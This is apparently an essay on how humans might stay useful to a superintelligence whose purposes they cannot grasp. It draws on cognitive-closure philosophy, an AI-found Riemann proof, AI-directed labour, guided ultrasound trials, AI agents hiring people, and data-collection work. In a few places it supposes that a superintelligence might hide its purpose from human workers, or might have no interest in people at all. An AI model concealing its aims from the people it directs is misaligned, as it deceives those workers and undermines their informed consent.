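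Nagel argues that the world could contain things humans can never understand. He imagines people who never pass the mental age of nine and will never understand general relativity. If nobody else had ever lived, space would still curve around the stars, but nobody would be able to conceive of it. A philosopher among them who suggested that the world had features none of them could ever conceive of would be right, even if a colleague told him the suggestion made no sense. Nagel then imagines beings who stand to ordinary adults as adults stand to these people. They could truthfully say that some things are beyond us, and those things could still exist if the beings didn't.

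I can't find a good objection to this as an argument about possibility, and a superintelligence might be one of the beings Nagel imagined.

But Nagel's argument shows only that ideas beyond human reach are possible, not that any exist or that a superintelligence would build its plans on them. His nine-year-olds are also fairly capable. They can learn that a navigation satellite helps people find their way home, even though they can't learn the physics that keeps it accurate. They could probably also screw on one of its panels and see whether a green light came on.

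### McGinn's closed minds and the reply from tools

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people have already run into ideas they can't reach. He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the idea of an electron, even though electrons are part of nature. His best-known human example, from 1989, is how the brain produces consciousness. We observe our experiences only through introspection and neurons only by examining brains. McGinn argues that the connection between them is natural but that neither method can lead us to it. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he goes further and calls closure a biological law that we encounter everywhere, though he finds the existing explanations of it unimpressive.

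In *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, Boudry (2017) counts Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker among the "New Mysterians", who hold that humans will never be able to solve some problems.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People may be unable to represent the answer to a problem, or they may be able to represent it but never find it satisfying. Quantum mechanics is an example of the second. Physicists can write the theory down and use it to predict experimental results to many decimal places, yet many still find it bewildering. Perhaps people will find the right theory of consciousness and still feel, long afterwards, that it leaves something out.

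Boudry and Vlerick also argue that people keep extending what they can represent. A student with pencil and paper can calculate distances in a ten-dimensional space, for example, even though nobody can picture one. In a paper on overcoming cognitive limits, Boudry and his co-authors distinguish the limits of an unaided brain from those of a brain helped by tools and other people. Because people can combine these aids in endlessly many ways, Boudry and his co-authors want mysterians to show that no combination would bring a given mystery any closer to a solution.

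This standard is hard to meet, because no mysterian could survey every possible combination. It would be just as unfair to ask Boudry to prove that some combination always works. But he is right that people, unlike dogs, can write down an unfinished thought and hand it to someone else. A dog's failure at long division is therefore weak evidence about where humans will get stuck.

Even if McGinn is right, the consequences for work may be small. Anaesthetists switch consciousness off every day without knowing how the brain produces it, and on McGinn's view they never will. They still know what to do, what it is for and how to check that it has worked, and their work is among the better paid in a hospital.

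### Deutsch's claim and the limits of time and memory

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that humans can understand anything that can be explained. He argues that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, so no other mind can process information in a way that humans in principle cannot. Other minds can only be faster or have more memory, and people can make up for both with machines. He says that believing parts of nature can never be understood is like believing in the supernatural.

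The step from computing to understanding is the weak one, because Turing's human computer needed no insight into the calculation. Deutsch also has to assume that people can form any explanation that another mind can form. The record of science makes this assumption a reasonable guess, but McGinn denies it.

Time and memory are a more practical obstacle. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the unpublished write-up of one AI-assisted proof from November 2026 runs to 60,000 pages. A reader who spent an hour on each page and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years to finish it, and by then would have forgotten most of the early pages. Notes would help, but understanding an argument often requires holding several ideas in mind at once. A reader who has to look each one up may follow every step without seeing why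 the argument works.

Deutsch could answer that people might enlarge their memories or find a shorter explanation. Enlarging their memories might well work, but they would then no longer be much like the humans whose prospects are in doubt. A shorter explanation may exist for some ideas but not others. Where none exists, Deutsch could still be right that people can understand the idea in principle, but a worker who needs decades to understand a job is no use to an employer who needs it done within days.

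### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether experts can learn from a machine that has surpassed them. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach those ideas to people.

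The researchers first compared how AlphaZero's network represented its own games and human games, and found features in its own games that were missing from the human ones. They then searched the network for concepts, meaning patterns of internal activity that help explain why it prefers one line of play to another. They tested whether another AI could learn a concept, to check that it carried useful information, and compared it with patterns in human games and in AlphaZero's to check that it was new.

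Four of the world's top grandmasters then each tackled positions that illustrated the concepts, to set a baseline. Next, they studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, along with part of the search behind them. They learned from examples because nobody had a ready-made definition of the concepts. All four did better on new positions afterwards than they had at first.

The study tested only four players and compared them with their own earlier scores, so practice may account for some of the gain. More importantly here, Schut and colleagues dropped any concept that another AI could not learn, so they could hardly have discovered an unteachable one. The grandmasters also already knew the purpose of the moves, because both they and AlphaZero play for checkmate. Still, the study is good evidence that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge fairly quickly.

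### Proofs that nobody understood

Mathematicians got a harder test on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

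Checking the proof took about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs found every step valid, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that Alpöge, who had chosen the approach, admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

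Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a similar complaint in September. In a declaration published on Tao's blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous solutions used to bring new ideas, which mathematicians spent years explaining in talks and simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that AI will produce so many rushed answers that there will be no time for this.

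In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that understanding has never been complete. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that mathematicians rely on even though it runs to thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. He expects that it may take many people working together to interpret what an AI produces. If so, humans could collectively understand an idea that is too big for any one person.

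Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the main argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These properties can conflict. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size must be zero.

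That is an outline, and mathematicians are still some way from understanding the details. Rubinstein's written account had reached 265 pages by November 22 but lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Root.cz describes two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that AI systems did much to write and no human has fully reviewed.

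So far there is little sign of an idea that people can't grasp. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought Alpöge's proof had completely different ingredients, but these need not be beyond human understanding. Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Alpöge's proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Alpöge admitted that much of the proof's original length was clutter.

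These cases may make human understanding seem greater than it is, though. People posed the Riemann hypothesis in terms they had invented, so any proof had to connect with human mathematics at the end. A question that a superintelligence asked for its own reasons need not connect with anything people know. On the other hand, AI systems did much of the shortening and explaining, which suggests that a superintelligence that wanted people to understand it could do most of the teaching.

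### Building from a plan

People can already check a proof without understanding its ideas. Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading the Lean proofs that OpenAI had released and checking that they were internally consistent, and says he didn't understand any of them. He knew what to do next and could tell whether a proof had passed. Other people may come to understand those proofs, but his checks would have worked the same way if nobody ever could.

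The same can be true of physical work. Suppose a superintelligence sends an electrician the plan for a device with 200 parts. The plan shows where each part goes and lists the voltages she should measure at nine points when she has finished. She builds the device in a weekend and all nine readings are right, but she can't predict what it will do. It might open garage doors, or it might serve a purpose she couldn't grasp even after a lifetime of lessons. Building and testing it is equally difficult in either case.

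Her ignorance starts to matter when the plan doesn't cover something. If the shop has run out of one of the parts, she needs to know what it does before she can choose a substitute, but she may not need to know much. For example, the part might steady a voltage that drives a pump, which keeps something cold. An idea beyond human reach would stop her from understanding the later steps in this chain, including the reasons and perhaps the final purpose, but she could still replace the part if she knew that it steadies the voltage.

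The nine readings are also only a substitute for what the superintelligence wants, and the superintelligence has to find them. For some tasks there may be no substitute, because people can't perceive or describe any difference between a good result and a bad one. The electrician could still build the devices, but the superintelligence would have to inspect each one itself.

Like the worker mixing unexplained powders, she would have more trouble deciding whether to take the job. She could at least ask about effects she understands, such as whether the device will burn her house down. A superintelligence could answer in plain English, but she would have to trust its answers.

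## Physical work under a machine's direction

The electrician with the plan for an unexplained device is useful mainly because she can do physical work. A superintelligence could presumably write thousands of such plans a day, but it would need people or existing machines to carry them out. Physical work may therefore be the first thing it wants from people.

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives several reasons to expect AI to automate thinking before manual work. Documents and meeting notes already record how people do office jobs, whereas data on how to plaster a wall is expensive to collect. Robotics companies now pay people to film themselves doing chores (Komando, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, 2026). Office work can also happen entirely on computers, which avoids physical obstacles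 such as rusty bolts. And once a company has trained a capable AI, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas building millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

### A tenfold increase in output

Forethought calls the period in between "AI-directed human labour". Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise each of them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to improve the methods of whole factories, and coordinate people on large projects by changing everyone's plans when something went wrong. Suppose an apprentice plumber is about to open a valve. The AI tells him to shut the one behind it first, sees that the pipe has corroded, and asks the tiler due that afternoon to come the next day. None of this requires new machinery, so it could spread quickly if regulators and workers accepted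 it.

Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken over move to manual ones |

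The three figures multiply to 12, which the note rounds down to 10. It describes the work as rough and all of these gains as uncertain. The last figure, a doubling of the manual workforce, looks the weakest to me. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce would not double even if every office worker changed jobs, and many office workers might prefer to retire. Without the doubling, the estimate falls to six. The other two figures may overlap, since some firms are productive because they have hired good workers.

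One critic thought the estimate might be much too low because it assumes too narrow a spread of ability. In one study behind the first figure, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times the average. But if extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve, the best workers could be many times better than the rest. The critic added that most studies measure work in which nobody could stand out that much. A bus driver, for example, can't finish the route in a quarter of the usual time. Someone else replied that output usually follows a bell curve, except in elite intellectual jobs.

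A wide gap between the best workers and the rest would raise the estimate only if an AI could pass on what makes the best workers good. Some plasterers are fast because they know which wall to do first, and an AI could tell a novice that. But spoken instructions can't replace the manual skill that makes other plasterers fast, which they built over twenty years of practice.

### Heart scans by beginners

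Medical researchers have tested how much software can help a beginner scan a heart with ultrasound. The person scanning has to hold a probe against the patient's chest and tilt it until the heart comes into view from a standard angle. The ribs get in the way, the lungs move and every chest is different, so hospitals normally leave the job to specialists.

The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises an early trial of guided beginners that Narang and colleagues published in 2021. Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound took a short course and then scanned 240 patients from ten angles. The software gave them instructions for moving the probe, displayed an image-quality meter and saved a clip when the picture was good enough. Experts could judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and check for fluid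 around the heart in 98.8% of cases. They could judge the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%.

*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar trial with a different program. Eight nurses had half a day of training, practised on up to nine patients each, and then scanned 30 patients each. An expert also scanned each of the 240 patients without AI. Five cardiologists, who didn't know who had done which scan, found all 240 of the nurses' scans good enough to answer the same four questions. The nurses did worse than the experts on some harder views. They got a usable picture of the inferior vena cava, a large vein that leads to the heart, in 78.3% of patients, compared with 98.3% for the experts.

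The quality of the saved clips suggests how much of the skill came from the software. When the program recorded automatically because the picture had reached the required standard, 99.7% of clips were good enough for diagnosis. When no picture reached that standard and the program saved the best one so far, 93.9% were. When the nurses decided for themselves when to record, only 40.5% were. The nurses probably recorded manually when a patient was difficult to scan, so this comparison exaggerates how badly they judged the pictures. Even so, many of them probably couldn't reliably tell a good picture from a bad one.

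The software therefore gave the instructions, one small movement at a time, and did most of the checking of whether they had worked. The nurses already understood the purpose, because they knew what a heart does and why a doctor wants to look at one. They also knew how to get a frightened patient to roll onto their left side. The trials show that software can fill in the lower levels of understanding for people who already have much of the rest, but they didn't test whether this would work if nobody in the room knew what a heart was.

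They also suggest that human slowness need not matter much in this kind of work. An instruction such as "tilt it up a little" carries only a few bits of information, and the nurse can act on it immediately.

Neither trial had a group of beginners who scanned without the software, so neither shows how much difference it made. Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, gave 38 junior doctors a portable scanner for two weeks, with AI guidance for a randomly chosen half. They tested everyone on a different scanner afterwards. Those who had practised with guidance took a median of 151 seconds to get five views of the heart, compared with 267 seconds for the others, and their pictures were better. They had used the device only about five times each. The test measured what the doctors had learned, so the results suggest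 that supervision can take less effort over time as workers come to need fewer instructions.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) tested 14 novices and 10 doctors with more experience on one view of the heart. AI assistance improved the pictures only for the experienced group. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (2026), health workers, nurses and doctors in rural and remote communities scanned 181 people after one day in a training lab. Only 72% of their pictures from beside the breastbone and 55% from the tip of the heart were good enough for diagnosis, although quality improved after the first ten scans. Lungs may be easier to scan. *Advances in bedside imaging* describes a study at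 several hospitals that found no significant difference in quality between lung scans by AI-guided staff and scans by experts.

A superintelligence would presumably give better directions than any of these programs, which can only guide a probe. But the programs had an advantage, because people already understood the job. Kumar and colleagues report that the developers of their software trained and tested it on more than 50,000 heart scans labelled by cardiologists and sonographers. For a job that nobody had done before, a superintelligence would have to learn for itself what mistakes people tend to make with their hands.

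### Errands for AI agents

AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people for physical work. RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, lets an agent search for people by skill, location and price, book one and pay when the job is done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first offers. One agent offered $100 for someone to stand in a crowded place with a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign." Another offered $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing, and a third posted a job collecting a package from a post office.

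These jobs take very little understanding. A courier needs to know the address and the opening hours, but not what is in the package. Whoever posts a task also states what proof they want back, so the worker knows what counts as success.

Far more people wanted this work than there was work to do. A few days after the launch, the site claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand people for each agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing in that time.

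The best figures come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which covers all 303 listings that were public on February 20. The median payment was $25 per worker. Some listings were for hundreds of workers, so there were 12,049 places in total, and the listings had drawn 50,953 applications. The site marked only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone being hired. By then the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

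That count dates from the site's first month, and demand may have grown since. The number of workers has not grown much lately. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported the platform's figure of more than 776,000 in July, and RentAHuman claimed just over 787,000 profiles on its front page in early December.

It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 204 of the 303 listings came through the site's web form, which people normally use, and the other 99 came through channels built for software. But programs operating a browser may have posted some of the 204, and a human may have written a script that posted some of the 99. The applicants couldn't tell either, because the site labelled nearly every poster as human, including those behind all 99 listings from the software channels.

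JURIST points out that even a real AI agent usually works for a company or a developer. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* noted that people still seemed to be setting up or testing many of the tasks. By December the site aimed much of its front page at people with errands and gave them the option of letting their AI agent choose the worker.

Within weeks, hundreds of thousands of people volunteered on RentAHuman to take orders from software, for small payments and often without being told what the work was for. This is weak evidence that AI systems want human labour for their own purposes, but much better evidence that a system that did want it could find willing workers.

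### AI managers with human staff

A few people have worked for AI managers for months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, rented a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and offered some applicants jobs after one phone call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). The staff unlock the doors, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters. In Stockholm, the company put another agent, Mona, in charge of a café. Mona determined that the café needed people to make the coffee and hired baristas, an Andon Labs employee told Euronews (2026).

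The workers in both places have often understood the business better than the manager. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. In San Francisco, Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported in August that one employee said she had to "boss the boss" more than usual, and that the shop was down $62,000.

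These managers also rely on people. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that humans at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and that the company formally employs the shop's staff on guaranteed pay.

A superintelligence would not need a barista to warn it about eggs, so that kind of understanding should become less valuable as managers improve. Another of the shop's failures might persist, though. The Next Web reports that two visitors tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty understood the shop's purpose but couldn't take their money because nobody had given the staff permission. Any employer that makes all the decisions itself, however intelligent, will have this problem when the connection fails. To avoid it, the employer has to let workers use their own judgement, which makes their understanding matter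 again.

### How long the demand might last

Forethought expects robots to take over physical work because people can work only so efficiently. Once AI direction has brought most workers close to that limit, getting much more physical work done requires building machines to do it. Robots can also help build more robots, so their numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

A robot that could replace a plumber would need good software and a good body. A superintelligence might write the software quickly, since that is intellectual work, but building the robots would take longer. Forethought estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, at a cost of roughly $30,000 to $150,000 each. It guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If prices fell at the same rate, a robot that cost $100,000 in 2025 would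 cost $50,000 sometime between 2026 and 2029.

The note estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot as capable as a person could work day and night, which triples its output, and good direction might double it again, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The true figure is probably longer, because rapid growth would require new factories, which are expensive and slow to build, but cheap AI planning would lower the cost of making each robot. After these adjustments, the note estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year, though elsewhere it says "a few years", compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

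These figures give a rough estimate of how long people would stay useful while the machines were being built. A billion robots working day and night could do more than the whole human workforce does now, and going from 100,000 robots to a billion takes a little over 13 doublings. If each doubling took a year, people would stay useful for about 13 years. But Forethought expects production to speed up with experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first doubling of robots took a year, the whole process would last just under six years. If the first doubling took three years, the process would last about 17.

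These figures could easily be wrong in either direction. A shortage of some metal or a ban on new factories would give people more time, while they would have less if a superintelligence found something faster to build than humanoid robots, such as very small machines that copy themselves. One critic doubted that there would be a period of AI-directed labour, and asked why a superintelligence would bother to instruct people when it could take over an old factory and adapt some drones. It probably would do that for some work, but most existing factories still rely on people to load and clean the machines and clear jams, and drones are not much good at those jobs.

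Robots would also replace some workers sooner than others. They already do best at repetitive work in places designed for it, such as welding car bodies. People would keep irregular jobs longest, such as finding a leak behind a wall or getting a boiler down a narrow staircase. These jobs are also the hardest to describe in advance, so the last people still employed would depend heavily either on their own understanding or on an AI that watched every move they made.

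## Gathering data, giving judgements and being studied

A plumber who mends a pipe in front of an AI's camera also gives the AI a recording of how to do it. People could therefore be useful as a source of information even if nobody needed their physical work. They can record what is around them, judge whether something is good (which usually takes the most understanding), or be studied themselves (which takes none).

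### Typing old books into a computer

Many websites make visitors type distorted letters to prove they are human, a test known as a CAPTCHA. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues estimate in *reCAPTCHA* that people were doing this more than 100 million times a day in 2008. Libraries and companies were scanning old books and newspapers, but software couldn't read about 20% of the words in faded prints. The researchers put the website visitors' effort to use by showing them those words.

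Two programs first tried to read each scanned word. If they disagreed, or the word wasn't in the dictionary, the system put it beside a control word it already knew, distorted both and asked a visitor to type them. The visitor couldn't tell which was which. Anyone who got the control word right was probably human, so the system recorded their reading of the other word as a plausible guess. Each human guess counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to win. Two people were therefore enough if one of the programs agreed with them, and otherwise it took three.

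In one year, visitors deciphered more than 440 million words, the difficult parts of about 17,600 books. The researchers checked 24,080 words from old issues of the *New York Times* and found the system had got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for one of the programs alone. It made 216 errors, only slightly more than the 189 made by two professional transcribers.

Yong (2008) wrote in *Using our powers for good* that most of these people were completely unaware that they were helping. They understood the instruction but couldn't have checked the result, since each saw a single faded word without the sentence around it. The system checked the results by comparing strangers' answers, so supervision took almost no effort. The system still relied on what people already knew. Visitors from English-speaking countries passed slightly more often than others, and everyone did better with longer words,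 which are easier to guess from a few legible letters.

Work like this tends to disappear as software improves. The system used only words that software couldn't read, so, as von Ahn and his colleagues pointed out, any program that learned to pass the test could also have improved the reading software. Software has since become good at reading distorted words. A superintelligence would probably want human eyes only where it had no camera or hadn't thought to look. A person can report the height of a river every morning just by following the instruction, but to report "anything unusual" they need some idea of what the reports are for.

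### Filming chores for robots

Robots still struggle with tasks such as sewing or feeling for a phone in a handbag, so companies are collecting footage of people using their hands. The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*, an investigation by openDemocracy, cites an estimate that robotics laboratories may spend over $1.5 billion in three years on 100 million to one billion hours of this footage, or roughly $1.50 to $15 an hour. Scale AI, a data company, had gathered more than 100,000 hours when MIT Technology Review reported on the trade.

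Another company, Micro1, sends people a head mount for a camera, filming instructions and a list of chores, and expects at least 10 hours of video a week, according to KION, a Californian television station. Micro1 had about 4,000 people doing this. At 10 hours a week each, they would need almost 50 years to record 100 million hours.

Micro1's recorders know that the film is for robots, which helps them choose what to record. KION reports that the company encourages them to film any job they would like a robot to take over. A person who knew only that they had to film for 10 hours might choose something less useful, such as watching television.

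People can know what a task is for without knowing what it pays. *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* describes Kled, an app that told users that a film of them taking out the trash would help with training. It labelled the job "medium pay" without giving a figure, though the company planned to add rates for many tasks.

Garment workers near Delhi learned much less. The Wire reports that staff at two factories had to wear head cameras for two weeks in spring 2026. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a start-up that collected film of factory work and offered owners free reports on how their employees used their time. None of the 20 workers interviewed had learned the real reason from their employers. Human resources staff at one factory said that clients would see how good the work was and place more orders. A supervisor at the other said the filming was for "training" but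 didn't say whose. Some managers didn't know the reason either, and one made up an explanation about training future employees because senior management hadn't given any.

The footage could still have been useful even though the workers didn't know what it was for. A robot company wants to record a tailor's manual skill, and she sews a sleeve in much the same way whatever the camera is for. But the workers suspected that AI was involved, so they opened the cameras and watched the clips on their phones. Many kept taking the cameras off. One manager found it hard to motivate them without knowing the purpose, and said that no worker wore a camera for all eight hours. Other causes besides secrecy were that the headsets got hot and gave people headaches, and that the factories were in a wage dispute.

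The tailors might have reacted even worse to the truth. One said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. The people who marked tumour cells online did more work when told what it was for, but they were helping medical research, whereas the tailors may have been training their replacements. An employer whose workers would dislike its purpose has a reason to hide it, and a superintelligence might often be in that position.

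Demand for recordings might also run out sooner than demand for repairs. A plumber has to fix each leak separately, but one good recording of a repair can help train every robot built afterwards. Once a superintelligence had enough video of people folding shirts, it would have no reason to pay for more.

### Choosing between research proposals

It is harder to get useful judgements from people who don't know what the judgements are for. Anyone who can read can type out a faded word from a book they have never heard of, but they can't judge which of two research proposals is better without knowing what the research is meant to achieve. A proposal might offer a precise way to measure one kind of lying by AI models. If the models people should worry about would lie in some other way, the project could meet all its goals and still waste a year. To notice this, a judge would need to understand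 the purpose of the research and many of the reasons behind it.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make choices of this kind. They used a model to write proposals for AI safety research, and groups of four experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated rate of agreement was 53% before the discussion and, for judgements they felt strongly confident about, 68% afterwards. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, and estimate that other researchers would agree with the choice between them 77% of the time.

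The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models were scored against the researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right.

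But one detail suggests that the models were missing something. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it can have agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is much worse than chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question it was given, much as an employee might follow the wording of an order and forget its purpose.

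AI does much better when its judgements are tested against results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The models and experts described each experiment without writing any code, and a separate AI program ran it and reported back. They then used the report to design the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach some score, the model would typically need about 17. This margin is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but it was growing quickly. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much to run as the experts cost to employ.

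Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. People seem to keep an advantage where the answer takes years to arrive or never does. *IdeaTaste* (2026) studies work closer to this kind. Six language models were given research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the humans but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts compared the two without knowing which was which, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which counts against the idea that the models had found opportunities people had missed. However, the experts were only predicting which proposals would succeed.

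Current models have these weaknesses, but a superintelligence would presumably choose research projects better than any human. Human judgement would keep its advantage longer where humans set the standard. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that AI can take over safety problems that come with a score, but that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

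In both cases the purpose belongs to people, so they can judge well whether the work serves it. If the purpose belonged to a superintelligence, the superintelligence would be the authority on that. A human judge who couldn't grasp the purpose might rely on superficial features, like someone choosing between two poems in a language they can't read.

### Whether AI would go on learning from people

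In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human judgement eventually holds AI back. If experts score an AI's suggestions before anyone has tried them, the AI can't learn a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. It would learn more from measured results, such as the strength of a new material. They give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with software checking its work.

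People could still report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise or how much their head hurt, and an AI could learn from the answers. These reports take very little understanding. Someone eating the cake needn't know which ingredient has changed or why anyone wants to know. The work is more like what the ants did when they sniffed cancer cells than like choosing research projects, because the person provides a reaction and somebody else interprets it.

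People would be hard to replace as a source of reports of what they feel, since nobody else can feel their headaches. But a superintelligence would have to want the information. It might want to know whether people enjoy a cake because it cares about their enjoyment, or because it wants to sell them cake. If it had no interest in people and didn't need their money or cooperation, it would have no use for their opinion of the cake.

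AI companies still want a lot of human data. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a system that captures how Meta's employees do their work so that AI can learn to do it. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which had built its business on data from contractors. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed data workers from 30 countries, told AFP that new generative models would need human-checked data for as long as they depended on automated learning.

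Despite this demand, the workers have not always had good terms. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites reports that a platform used by Google made workers give up their right to sue collectively, and that people improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions.

There is also some evidence that AI systems are not yet very good at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly, with little sign of improvement. It tested whether models can keep learning after training, as Silver and Sutton expect future systems to do for as long as they operate. AlphaProof learned during training, so the result doesn't count against the part of their argument that relies on AlphaProof.

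Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without human data altogether. It trains its systems from scratch by trial and error, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia has invested in the company, so its optimism is unsurprising. Trial and error is easier in mathematics, where software can check a proof, than in a clothing factory, where someone first has to build a robot and let it waste material while it learns.

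Both sides could therefore be right at different times. Film of tailors is valuable now because robot practice is too expensive to replace it. A superintelligence with plenty of robots could let them practise and check the cloth to see whether the seam was straight. Human data would then be worth most in roughly the same period as human labour, before the machines were ready.

### Humans as evidence and as a backup

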